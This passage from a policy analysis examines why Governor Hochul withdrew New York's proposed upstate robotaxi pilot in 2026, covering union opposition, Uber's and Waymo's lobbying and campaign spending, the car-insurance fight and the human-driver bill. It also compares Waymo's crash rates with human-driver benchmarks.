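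The drivers' distrust comes largely from their experience with Uber. Within about five years of its arrival, app-based rides in New York City outnumbered yellow-cab rides, and many cab owners were left with large debts on their medallions. Several drivers killed themselves in the late 2010s. Desai told Route Fifty that drivers had "battle scars to remind us of lessons." State Senator Jeremy Cooney, who is thinking of passengers, draws the opposite lesson from the same years, that upstate New York waited too long for ride-hailing.

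Waymo responds that change will come slowly and bring new jobs, and it is working with Bronx Community College on a training curriculum. David Alexis, a former ride-hailing driver, told Route Fifty that he had heard no talk of training or support for the drivers themselves. There will also probably be fewer new jobs than old ones, because a robotaxi company saves money by using less labor for each ride.

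Transport unions objected, although the plan covered taxis and not the buses and trains their members operate. Carolyn Rinaldi, vice president of the union local that represents school bus workers in and around New York City, told Streetsblog she felt the companies were "looking to replace all of us." John Samuelsen, who leads the Transport Workers Union, rejects the idea that automation is inevitable. He told Route Fifty that people predicted fully automated subway trains in the 1960s, but New York's trains still have two-person crews because of the union. A more recent example is Massachusetts, where the governor's office dropped a provision to legalize driverless ride-hailing after a union of app drivers objected, according to *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026).

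The Independent Drivers Guild has support from Uber, Streetsblog reported. Uber and its drivers often disagree about pay, but Waymo would compete with both. Josh Gold, a senior policy director at Uber, told Route Fifty that Uber's wish to slow down had nothing to do with competition from Waymo. Legislators should still treat the Guild's campaign as partly Uber's, and Chamber of Progress's campaign as partly Waymo's. Desai's alliance, which has fought for protections for app drivers, also opposes robotaxis.

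### Local firms and out-of-state profits

Owners of taxi and livery companies also objected. On 13 January, the day Hochul announced the plan, six industry groups attacked it in a joint press release, the Black Car Fund's *For-Hire Vehicle Industry, Drivers Warn Gov. Hochul Proposal to Welcome Driverless Cars* (2026). Avik Kabessa, who runs the car service Carmel, warned that two or three companies could take over trips that now go to hundreds of thousands of drivers. Cira Angeles, who speaks for livery base owners, said out-of-state companies used New York as a testing ground and left local workers and small businesses to bear the harm.

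The complaint about money leaving the state is stronger against Waymo than it was against Uber. Uber, also a California company, takes a cut of each fare, but the driver's share goes to someone who lives and shops nearby. A robotaxi company keeps that share too and spends only part of it on local cleaners, mechanics and electricity.

Supporters reply that passengers would gain from competition. Rodney Stanford of the American Council of the Blind of New York hoped competition would improve fares "or at least stabilize pricing," according to Streetsblog Empire State's *Bill Watch*. Dave Brown, a transport operator and vice president of an upstate taxi and limousine association, expected any low prices to be temporary. He told Rochester Beacon that Uber had also started cheap and now sometimes charged more than a cab. Both could be right if fares fall at first and rise once local competitors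 have closed.

Brown does not object to the technology and can imagine buying self-driving cars for his own fleet, but the $1 million application fee in Hochul's plan would have made that difficult.

### Snow, school buses and blackouts

Kevin Barwell, president of Brown's association, said in the January press release that companies had not adequately tested autonomous vehicles in snow and ice. His objection is a good reason for more winter tests with a person at the wheel, like Waymo's in Buffalo, before the state allows paid service. It does little to justify a permanent ban, which he did not ask for. He wanted proof of safety in real winter conditions, strong local support and rigorous state oversight.

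The industry groups also pointed to problems in other states, where Waymo cars had driven into active police scenes, passed stopped school buses and frozen in the road during power outages. Tomas Fret, president of Rinaldi's local, asked Streetsblog what would happen if a car's computer shut down in front of a school bus.

Waymo responded by citing its overall record. Its spokesman, Ethan Teicher, told Streetsblog that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did in the same places. That claim is important, but it does not fully answer the complaint about blackouts, because a stalled car can cause a death by delaying an ambulance, and a count of crashes would not include that death.

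Some legislators doubted that a computer should drive at all. Assembly Member Karines Reyes, a Bronx Democrat, told Streetsblog Empire State that driving should definitely be left to human judgment, because robotaxis would share the road with pedestrians and erratic drivers. Stanford told the same outlet that robotaxis would obey the law more reliably than people do. Good enough crash data should change Reyes's mind if she doubts how well the cars perform, but it could not if she thinks such decisions belong to people however well the machines perform.

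### A way into New York City

Most of the drivers and legislators who fought the plan were from New York City, which it would not have directly affected. They opposed it because they expected the city to be next. Ira Goldstein, who runs the Black Car Fund, said the plan's "trajectory" mattered, not its geography, and called expansion after an upstate launch "inevitable." New York Communities for Change, an activist group, told Streetsblog that companies try risky technologies in less populated areas first, then press regulators to allow those technologies in dense cities.

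Supporters of the proposal hardly deny that Waymo wants to operate in New York City. The company's website lists New York among its upcoming cities, and its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has said it would be "odd" for the city to be left out, Route Fifty reported.

But "inevitable" is too strong, because the legislature would have had to pass another law to let robotaxis into the city. The pilot would have made that law easier to pass if it went well and harder if it went badly. People who mainly fear crashes therefore had a reason to support a pilot, since the city would have learned from what happened upstate. Fernando Mateo of the New York State Federation of Taxi Drivers asked for something close to that in August 2025, when he told WABC that Waymo should prove its cars on the West Coast or in secluded places, "but not New York City." Those who mainly fear for drivers' jobs had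 reason to fight even a small pilot, because its success would have been the worst outcome for them.

### The human-driver bill

Reyes and State Senator Luis Sepulveda, also a Bronx Democrat, responded to Hochul's plan with a bill officially described as requiring a driver in every vehicle for hire. Press reports called it a "ban on robotaxis." The New York State Assembly's *A10087 Summary* lists Reyes's Assembly version, A.10087, as the same bill as Sepulveda's Senate version, S.9038.

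The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9038A* (2026) would prohibit a vehicle for hire from running on an automated driving system without a human driver "seated behind the steering wheel and engaged in the task of driving." It would add the prohibition, in one sentence, to a section of the traffic law on vehicle equipment, next to a rule that passengers must be able to open a taxi's doors from inside.

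Driverless taxis were already illegal in New York under the one-hand rule and the limits of the testing law. The bill would ban them explicitly, so they would stay illegal even if the legislature repealed the one-hand rule. A later legislature could also repeal the explicit ban.

The words "engaged in the task of driving" may restrict more than the sponsors intended. A safety operator who only watches the road is arguably not driving, so the bill could stop a company from charging for rides even with an operator aboard. Minneapolis has considered a looser rule that would require each car to carry a safety monitor paid at least the minimum wage (Rogelberg, 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*).

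The bill would not cover privately owned cars or tests without paying passengers, such as Waymo's in Manhattan. But the Independent Drivers Guild wanted to ban testing as well as commercial service. Its petition for such a ban had gathered over 20,000 signatures by the time Hochul withdrew her plan, according to WRVO's *In reversal, Hochul says no way on Waymo outside New York City* (2026).

Sepulveda's position is less absolute than his bill, which contains no training program or phase-in. He told Streetsblog Empire State that he was "not against the technology" and would be open to job training for displaced drivers, though he doubted that Waymo would settle for anything short of dominating the industry. Waymo replied that the bill ignored communities that wanted a safer and more accessible alternative.

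The sponsors amended the bill in March and named it the "take the wheel act." By then the Assembly version had seven sponsors, according to the New York State Assembly's *Take the Wheel Act* (2026). One of them, Micah Lasher, also sponsors a bill that would let autonomous vehicles into New York City as licensed taxicabs. Neither house has voted on the human-driver bill. The Senate version is in the Transportation Committee, which Cooney chairs.

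### The Siena survey

A survey by the Siena Research Institute, a university polling center, found that nearly 60% of upstate residents were opposed. The Black Car Fund, which provides workers' compensation to for-hire drivers, paid for the survey. Most New Yorkers in the poll feared job losses and said they would feel unsafe sharing the road with driverless cars, according to *Hochul's self-driving push hits resistance* (2026), a local news summary dated 9 February. Ten days later, WRVO reported that self-driving cars were "deeply unpopular" in the state, without naming the poll's sponsor or quoting its questions.

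Both omissions matter. The Fund had condemned Hochul's plan weeks before the results came out. A client often has a say in a poll's questions and in whether to publish the answers, though it usually cannot make a reputable pollster draw a skewed sample. People who have just answered questions about lost jobs and unsafe roads are likely to give a more hostile overall opinion. The wording of the main question also matters, because someone who dislikes driverless taxis in general might accept a pilot in a town that had asked for one.

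Even so, the distrust is probably real, because polls with no evident tie to the taxi industry also found it. In May, YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) asked 1,112 American adults which was safer for a pedestrian to meet at a crosswalk, and 61% chose a car driven by an average person, while 11% chose a driverless car. City & State's *Poll* (2026) found that only 32% of 500 New York City residents surveyed in January were interested in riding in a robotaxi.

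Supporters can reply that most of these people have never tried one. Only 5% of American adults had ridden in a driverless car by February, according to the Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026). Mass Transit reported that a San Francisco Chronicle poll found largely positive views in San Francisco, where robotaxis are common. Familiarity may well have made people there more favorable, although they may also have liked new technology more to begin with.

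### Acceptance on stricter terms

Open Plans, a New York City group that campaigns for streets with fewer cars, was close to outright refusal in January. In its statement on Hochul's plan, Open Plans wrote that there were "too many unanswered questions" to allow driverless vehicles anywhere in the state. It accused the companies of withholding safety data, and wanted penalties for traffic violations and protection for public transit and drivers' livelihoods. Its co-director, Sara Lind, told Route Fifty that robotaxis, "for all the fancy technology, are just cars." A robotaxi that never crashed would still take up road space, so safety data alone would not satisfy her. (Open Plans and Streetsblog, which covered the dispute closely, share a parent company.)

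In February, while the pilot was still in the budget, Open Plans and upstate groups signed a letter, *Autonomous Vehicle Authorization*, about the terms for allowing driverless cars. Cody Donahue of Reconnect Rochester, another signatory, told Rochester Beacon that the approach had changed because the state would probably allow the cars anyway. The groups therefore wanted public hearings, open data and a way to hold companies to account.

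Nineteen organizations signed. Most of them work on streets, cycling or transit:

- Reconnect Rochester, the Rochester Bicycling Club, GObike Buffalo and the Syracuse Urbanism Collective
- the Albany Bicycle Coalition, Capital Streets, the New York Bicycling Coalition and Parks & Trails New York
- Open Plans, the Tri-State Transportation Campaign, Vision Long Island and the LI Complete Streets Coalition
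- the New York Coalition for Transportation Safety and the Center for Community Transportation
- the Coalition for Economic Justice, the Climate Solutions Accelerator of the Genesee-Finger Lakes, and the South Asian Fund for Education, Scholarship and Training
- the Law Office of Peter W. Beadle and Cyclotour Guide Books

No taxi drivers' group, transport union or disability organization signed. The letter made five requests.

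**Local control.** The signatories wanted to require a resolution from the local governing body as proof of support and to let that body set its own rules. A city could offer incentives for service in neighborhoods with few buses, for example, or close a congested downtown to robotaxis. The letter cited Santa Monica, California, where officials had told residents that they had no power to act.

**Public data.** Companies would have to report their mileage, traffic violations, disengagements (when a car drops out of self-driving mode) and all crashes, with video, and the state would publish the reports. Waymo already publishes safety research, including a peer-reviewed study, but Donahue objected in Rochester Beacon that the company chooses what to disclose. A legal duty to report would address that objection even if Waymo has hidden nothing so far, and it would also apply to less open companies.

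**Time-limited licenses.** The signatories wanted each license to expire unless the company passed a review of its effects on safety, traffic, policing, emergency services and the local workforce. Hochul's bill had made those criteria optional. Supporters had little reason to resist this request, and Cooney had already told Streetsblog that there would be "testing, reauthorization." This was the only one of the five requests that mentioned workers. A review could have included job losses, but the signatories didn't ask for anything to replace drivers' lost income.

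The signatories wanted remote staff who assist the cars to hold a driver's license valid in New York, and companies to disclose how they trained them. A Waymo executive had told a U.S. Senate committee that 35 such workers were in the Philippines, Rochester Beacon reported. Waymo says these workers advise the software and do not drive, which would make the license less important. The signatories also wanted the state to require enough remote staff to handle an emergency. That seems more useful, since Waymo's San Francisco fleet had stalled during a blackout in December 2025.

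The signatories asked for a power to ticket driverless cars because Hochul's bill had left open who would pay if a robotaxi ran a red light. Police in Atlanta had complained that they had no process for citing a car with no driver.

Supporters later accepted the request that driverless cars be subject to traffic tickets but rejected the request for local control. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11500* (2026), a late-May bill to allow driverless cars in Albany and Rensselaer counties, would make a car's owner liable for its traffic violations. It would also bar every city, town and county from setting its own rules for driverless cars.

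## Why the governor withdrew the proposal

When Governor Hochul dropped the pilot in February, the only reason her office gave was that it lacked support. Journalists soon suggested other possible motives. She may have wanted to get unions on her side in a fight over car insurance, to avoid another dispute in an election year, or to please Uber, which was spending heavily on the insurance fight and on her re-election. Most likely, organized labor did object, and Hochul gave way quickly because she cared more about car insurance than about robotaxis.

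### Lack of support

The official explanation is accurate but incomplete. Some legislators had publicly opposed the plan. One of them, the Assembly sponsor of a bill to put speed limiters in reckless drivers' cars, told Streetsblog it was "really important that human beings are operating cars." A bill to remove the requirement for a human driver had also been in the legislature since 2021 without advancing, according to The City's *Where are driverless cars going in New York City?* (2025).

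But the legislature had not yet taken a position on Hochul's version. Assembly Member Karines Reyes, who wanted to ban robotaxis, told Streetsblog that she and her colleagues had not discussed it in conference, the private meeting where a party's members in one house work out their position. It had come up only at budget hearings. Reyes knew colleagues who opposed the plan, but she assumed the governor was hearing concerns from people outside the legislature.

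Reyes's remark does not contradict Hochul's spokesman, Sean Butler, who had mentioned stakeholders as well as legislators. A governor's staff can also ask the leaders of the two houses for their views without waiting for a conference. Still, Reyes attributed the withdrawal to something other than the legislature, even though she had good reason to credit it with a victory.

Most legislators seem to have been undecided rather than opposed. City & State's *Across NY, debate about the inevitability of driverless cars begins* (2026) reported in April that few were volunteering opinions on autonomous vehicles. The plan also had influential supporters. Jeremy Cooney, who chairs the Senate Transportation Committee, told Rochester Beacon that he had championed the technology since 2022. Brian Cunningham, a Brooklyn Democrat who sponsors an Assembly bill to allow driverless cars, told City & State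 that he wanted to be its "chief cheerleader." Lobbying records show that Waymo had invited him and at least 11 other state lawmakers to try its cars in other cities.

Accounts of the public opposition differ. Tangermann, drawing on a New York Times report, wrote in June in *Waymo Has Been Defeated by New York City* that an "outcry" had forced Hochul to retreat. On the day of the withdrawal, however, Streetsblog wrote that outside opposition was nowhere near a fever pitch. Political strategist Jack O'Donnell told its reporter that he had heard friction was building but was surprised it was enough to make Hochul give in so soon. He said it seemed "almost unprecedented" for a governor to drop her own initiative in the budget amendments.

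A deadline partly explains what surprised O'Donnell. After 19 February, Hochul would have needed the legislature's consent to remove the pilot. If she had waited, drivers' groups could have campaigned against it for months, and either house could have asked for something in return for passing it. But she could also have kept the pilot in the bill and traded it later for a concession. Giving it up for nothing makes more sense if she expected a benefit from someone outside the legislature, or if she thought the quarrel was already doing her more harm than the pilot was worth.

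Hochul seems to have decided late. Her motor vehicles commissioner, Mark Schroeder, defended the plan to legislators on 3 February. About a week before the withdrawal, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, told Bloomberg Television that the state had shown interest in launching robotaxis, Transport Topics reported. Neither seems to have expected the withdrawal, so the pressure on Hochul probably became serious only in the last two weeks or so.

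The official explanation, that the proposal lacked support in the legislature, also doesn't explain why Hochul persisted on car insurance, a policy she cared about. In March, both houses left her insurance changes out of their budgets as well, and Andrea Stewart-Cousins, the Senate majority leader, told Streetsblog NYC that the subject needed "a broader conversation." Hochul fought for two more months and got most of what she wanted.

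### The car-insurance changes

New York has no-fault car insurance. After a crash, an insurer pays an injured person's medical bills and lost wages, normally up to $50,000, regardless of who caused the crash. The injured person can sue for pain and suffering only if the injury is "serious" under state law. Hochul argued that fraud and lawsuits were driving up premiums. The insurance industry's research institute estimated that New York households paid an average of $1,935 for car insurance in 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *New York State Has Budget Deal That Includes Auto Insurance Reforms* (2026).

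Her January proposal had three main parts, as Jefferson (2026), in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*, described it:

- a narrower definition of "serious injury"
- a rule that drivers who were more than half at fault could not recover damages (until then their share of the blame reduced an award but never eliminated it)
- a change to joint and several liability, which can make one of several people at fault pay the whole award

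Hochul also wanted a $100,000 cap on damages for pain and suffering in certain accidents, according to Bloomberg's *Uber’s Lobbying Battle Against Trial Lawyers Snarls NY Budget* (2026). The limits on damages were Part EE of the same transportation bill that contained the robotaxi pilot.

Uber and the insurers supported her. The state's trial lawyers, who represent crash victims, argued that injured people would get less money and that premiums might not fall. Insurance Journal reported that their opposition was a major obstacle to a budget agreement.

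The legislature eventually passed the first two parts. The narrower definition of serious injury removed a category that had let people sue because an injury kept them from their daily activities for about 90 days. Hochul dropped the change to joint and several liability in the final negotiations. Legislators also won rules, which insurers disliked, that require state approval before insurers raise rates and bar them from using a driver's ZIP code or education to set prices.

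On 9 March, Streetsblog Empire State's *Monday Headlines* summarized a New York Times report that connected this fight to the robotaxi plan. According to the summary, Hochul wanted organized labor's help against the trial lawyers, but the prospect of Waymo replacing taxi and app drivers was causing growing conflict with the unions, and she withdrew the pilot partly to keep good relations with them. City & State summarized the same report more cautiously, writing that the decision "came as" Hochul sought labor's support, which establishes only the timing. Because both summaries rely on the same report, they count as one piece of evidence.

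The trade is plausible. Unions had no obvious reason to support limits on what injured people can recover, since their own members get hurt in crashes, so a favor on another issue could have helped persuade them. Hochul also had little to lose by granting it, because the pilot brought in almost no money and nobody had yet built anything that depended on it.

There is less evidence that any union kept its side of a bargain. Insurance Journal lists police and fire unions among the supporters of the insurance changes, but their members do not compete with robotaxis. Neither summary of the Times report names a drivers' or transport union that fought the pilot and then endorsed the insurance plan, which would be better evidence. The closest case is Conrad Tillard, a Brooklyn pastor and former State Senate candidate. He belongs to a coalition against driverless cars that first met publicly in March,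 and he also took Uber's side on car insurance. He told City & State that Uber had paid neither him nor his church.

Unions can also defeat a robotaxi plan when no insurance bill is at stake. In May, Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026) counted at least eight states where legislation on autonomous vehicles had stalled, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Minnesota. In Massachusetts, the governor's office dropped a similar provision after a drivers' union objected. Hochul might have lost or abandoned the pilot even without the insurance fight, but that fight better explains why she gave it up in February, before any negotiation.

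Waymo's later choices suggest that it also sees unions as a main obstacle. In September, a group it funds, A Better Road Forward, announced an advisory board that included Schroeder, by then the former motor vehicles commissioner. *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) reports that he said part of his role was to talk with unions, which had represented all 3,000 employees of his old department. The article also credits unions with helping to defeat the pilot.

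### Uber's interest in slowing Waymo

Uber had its own motive, because Waymo can take bookings through its own app, which leaves Uber with no commission. Uber has therefore lobbied elsewhere for a "hybrid network" rule, which would require any company that offers robotaxi rides to also offer rides with human drivers. Uber already has those drivers, while Waymo runs no mixed service. In *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app*, Popa (2026) described the rule as a gate that would put Uber between its rivals and their passengers.

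In New Jersey, an Uber lobbyist circulated wording that would have required human drivers to handle 85% of rides for three years on any platform with driverless cars. eWeek's *Uber and Waymo Push Competing Visions for Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026) noted in July that the pending bill did not include this wording. Manny Pastreich, who leads the service workers' union 32BJ, said that Uber and labor had sometimes been on the same side and that the pressure had helped delay the next stages of the rollout (Sellers, *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*, 2026). He did not link this pressure to Hochul's decision, and union leaders have an interest in claiming such successes.

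Uber also had access to Hochul. Streetsblog reported that by the day of the withdrawal, Uber had spent more than $3 million on advertisements for her insurance plan and its chief executive had donated to her campaign. Uber supports the Independent Drivers Guild, which welcomed the withdrawal. In January, Hochul's press office emailed Streetsblog talking points on insurance with an Uber spokesperson still copied, as Jefferson later described. Uber could easily have raised robotaxis in such exchanges.

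But Uber also had reasons to want the pilot. In 2025 it began offering Waymo's cars through its own app in Austin and Atlanta. According to Axios, it has more than two dozen partnerships with developers of autonomous vehicles and up to $10 billion at stake in them. Harry Hartfield, its policy director for autonomous vehicles, called New York City one of several "incredibly important markets." Hochul's bill would have let any qualified company apply, including Uber's partners.

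Senior Uber officials publicly argued for slowing the spread of driverless taxis, though the company was much less vocal about robotaxis than about insurance, Streetsblog Empire State observed. Uber's denial that competition from Waymo was the reason is hard to reconcile with its lobbying in New Jersey, but the New Jersey wording became public only in July and does not show that Uber asked Hochul for anything in February.

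Uber may not have needed to press for the withdrawal, since it would have benefited either way. Dropping the pilot kept a rival out of upstate New York, and if it won Hochul some goodwill from unions, it also helped the insurance plan that Uber cared about most.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Uber and its allies outspent Waymo by more than ten to one in the first half of 2026. Jefferson compiled the figures in August from reports to the state's lobbying and election regulators.

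| Spender | January to June 2026 | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens for Affordable Rates, an Uber-backed group | $12.7 million | Lobbying, almost all of it advertising and marketing |
| Uber | $10.3 million | Lobbying, including $9.1 million given to Citizens for Affordable Rates |
| Waymo | $1.1 million | Lobbying |
| New York State Trial Lawyers Association | $715,000 | Payments to three lobbying firms |
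| Political committee of Citizens for Affordable Rates | $11.97 million | Independent spending to support Hochul in the primary |

Adding the first two rows would count $9.1 million twice. Uber spent about $1.2 million on its own lobbying apart from that money, so the total for Uber and the group is just under $14 million. The $11.97 million is separate because it went to an election campaign. A City & State review, which Jefferson cites, traced all of the group's campaign money to Uber and found no other outside group of any size supporting Hochul in the primary.

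Estimates of Waymo's earlier spending conflict. Politico put it at $1.8 million or more since 2019, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *New york drops plan to legalize robotaxis waymo*. In April, City & State put the company's lobbying of city and state officials over the same period at $2.5 million or more, but in 2025 The City had already reported a total of more than $3 million. The oldest estimate is the highest, so the three reports probably counted different expenses. Waymo's spending seems to have sped up. According to Newsday, it spent a little over $500,000 on lobbying in the state in 2025 and twice that in the next six months.

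In Jefferson's article, the company that spent more also got more of what it wanted. Uber got most of its insurance plan, and Waymo got nothing. Blair Horner of the New York Public Interest Research Group, a watchdog, told Jefferson that Uber had spent whatever it needed to win. John Kaehny, who runs another watchdog, Reinvent Albany, called the combination of lobbying and campaign money "legal bribery." A spokesperson for Hochul replied that the governor considers only what is best for New Yorkers.

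Most of Uber's lobbying money came too late to have directly caused the withdrawal. Spending on the insurance advertisements rose from a little over $3 million on 19 February to nearly $9.6 million by late April, according to Bloomberg. So roughly three-quarters of the half-year total for Citizens for Affordable Rates probably came after Hochul dropped the pilot. She may have acted hoping for later support, but the spending totals cannot establish that.

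The withdrawal may also have affected how much each company spent. Waymo had less to lobby for once the pilot was out of the budget, while Uber had reason to keep spending because the insurance fight lasted until May. In April, Streetsblog Empire State's *Monday Headlines* cited a Times report that Uber had organized nearly 100,000 automated letters to legislators. Two companies with different requests are too few to show that money decides such disputes. The trial lawyers paid their lobbying firms much less than Uber's side spent, and Hochul still dropped one of her three main changes.

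### The election

Hochul faced a primary in June and a general election in November. She had retreated from a disputed transport policy in an election year before, when she halted New York City's congestion toll in June 2024, shortly before it was due to start. Fortune (2024) reported that suburban commuters and officials had objected to the toll, as had unions and others. Hochul was then helping to lead the Democrats' effort to win back seats in Congress and focusing particularly on suburban voters. She revived the toll at a lower rate after that year's election.

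Robotaxis were a smaller risk with voters than the toll. The toll would have charged drivers within weeks, but no company could have carried paying passengers under the pilot before 2027, after the election. The governor's Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, was not visibly campaigning on the issue. He is the county executive of Nassau, on Long Island, where the pilot would have applied, and his county spokesman did not respond when Newsday asked about the plan in January.

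Hochul also knew the date of the election when she proposed the pilot, so the election could explain her change of mind only together with something she learned in the following five weeks. That could have been the Siena survey's finding of upstate opposition, which was in the news by 9 February, or private warnings from unions. Unions supply endorsements and campaign volunteers, so a governor who wanted their help on insurance probably also wanted it in November.

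### Which explanation has the most evidence

Labor opposition is the best-supported explanation for the withdrawal. Hochul's office acknowledged objections from stakeholders, reporters named unions among them, and Waymo's allies now treat unions as groups they must win over. The next best-supported explanation is that Hochul gave up the pilot to help her insurance plan. The evidence is mainly one newspaper's reporting, but it explains why she dropped the pilot before negotiations began and spent months on the insurance plan, although both houses had left both measures out of their budgets. The insurance fight more likely than not influenced her decision, whether or not she had an explicit deal with any union.

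The election probably gave labor's objections more weight, but little evidence connects the election to the decision. A direct request from Uber is the weakest of the four explanations. Uber had the motive and the access, but nobody has shown that it made the request.

Lobbying reports could help settle whether it did. New York's lobbyists report every two months on what they lobbied about and whom they contacted, so the reports for January and February would cover the right period. But the pilot and the insurance limits were in the same bill, so a report that lists only the bill's number would not show which of them Uber's lobbyists had discussed.

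Hochul's calendars and her staff's correspondence with unions, Uber and Waymo between 3 and 19 February would be better evidence. Anyone can request these records under the state's Freedom of Information Law, although officials can withhold much of their internal deliberation. Testimony from a union leader about what Hochul's staff offered, or what the union threatened, would be more direct evidence of whether there was a trade. If Hochul made a new robotaxi proposal after the election and the insurance fight, that would also suggest that those two pressures had mattered in February. If she didn't, that would be weaker evidence that they hadn't, since the unions still object.

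## Are robotaxis safer than human drivers?

Hochul withdrew the pilot without taking a position on whether robotaxis are safe. There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on city streets in places with little snow. Deaths are still too rare to tell clearly whether the cars are also in fewer fatal crashes, and the published crash rates do not cover winters like upstate New York's.

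### How researchers make the comparison

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven, and researchers usually state it per million miles. Waymo's rate is fairly easy to calculate because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving AVs since 2021, and Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Its rivals publish little or no mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which covers driverless cars from several companies, compares only the mix of crash types, not how often the cars crash.

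Human crash rates are harder to measure, because people do not report every crash. Until June 2025, AV companies had to tell NHTSA about almost any contact, including scrapes that ordinary drivers would not report to the police. Counting all of those would make robotaxis look worse than they are. Most researchers therefore compare crashes serious enough to appear in both sets of records, such as those that injure someone or set off an airbag.

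NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police. Waymo corrects for this in its injury benchmark, which raises the human rate by nearly half. Without the correction, Waymo's latest figures would still show about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, rather than 82%.

Location makes a bigger difference. People crash more often per mile in dense neighborhoods, so Waymo bases its human benchmark on police records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. In San Francisco, the result is 6.71 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, used the wider urban area with no correction for unreported crashes and got 1.27. Waymo's cars had a much lower rate than either benchmark,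 but a percentage reduction alone doesn't show that the benchmarks differ by a factor of five.

Researchers also have to count crashes the same way for Waymo and for human drivers. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. Waymo's rate counts each of its cars that is in a crash, so it should be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes per mile. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo with the smaller number would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

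The last choice is which human drivers to compare robotaxis with. An average that includes drunk drivers and speeding teenagers is the right benchmark for estimating the effect of replacing typical driving with robotaxis. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and an Uber would want a comparison with professional drivers.

### Waymo's figures

Waymo's latest safety update (2026), published on 24 September, covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The rates below are vehicles in crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

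| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts, which work out to about 183, 80 and 3. They don't account for mistakes in the benchmark, which are probably the larger source of error. For injury crashes, the reduction ranged from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

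Waymo's cars avoid some kinds of crash much better than others. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. The reduction in rear-end crashes was only 48%, and these now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. IIHS found that the Waymo was usually the car in front, and better driving can do less to prevent being hit from behind.

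The newest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), is older than these figures. It covered 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, through January 2025. According to Waymo's summary, the rate of injury crashes was 92% lower than the human benchmark for pedestrians and 82% lower for both cyclists and motorcyclists. The rate of injury crashes at intersections was 96% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

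All six authors worked for Waymo. Peer reviewers can find faults in a method, but they do not collect the data again. Waymo's published list of crashes is a better safeguard, because outsiders can check it against the federal reports and Waymo would risk federal penalties by hiding a crash. However, outsiders have to trust Waymo's mileage figures.

Some of the reduction in injuries comes from robotaxis often driving with nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to hurt. But empty seats are unlikely to explain much of it, because crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82%, and an airbag can go off whether or not the robotaxi has a passenger.

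### Studies from outside the company

In *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) avoided Waymo's correction for unreported crashes by reading the federal crash reports one at a time and judging whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They began with 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and excluded about a quarter, for reasons such as a person driving or the car being on private property. They judged that 159 of the remaining 736 were, or might have been, serious enough to report. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of those, over about 50 million miles.

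That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, a 68% reduction (95% confidence interval 60–75%). For crashes with a known nonfatal injury, the reduction was 81% (68–89%). The sorting was subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" against the robotaxis, so they probably underestimated the reduction.

Results varied by city. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes. Streetsblog (2026) suggested that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent reporting to the police. Waymo (2025) said that California's police records miss many crashes that cause only property damage, which would make human drivers there look safer. This cannot fully explain the San Francisco figure, because Los Angeles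 is also in California. For injury crashes, which the police record more reliably, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human rate.

The study is independent of Waymo except for the mileage data, which the company supplied. IIHS's chief research officer also praises the company's openness on Waymo's website, under the heading of research partners. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the cars were safer "on a limited scale" but that the federal data were not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

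Insurance claims allow a comparison that doesn't rely on police records. Swiss Re, which insures insurance companies, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims, in which people seek money from the driver or company they blame for a crash. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) summarizes their first study, which covered only 3.8 million miles. Waymo had 0.78 property damage claims per million driverless miles, against 3.26 for human drivers, and no injury claims. A second study covered 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of human drivers' cars explains little of the difference.

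### The Hunter College report

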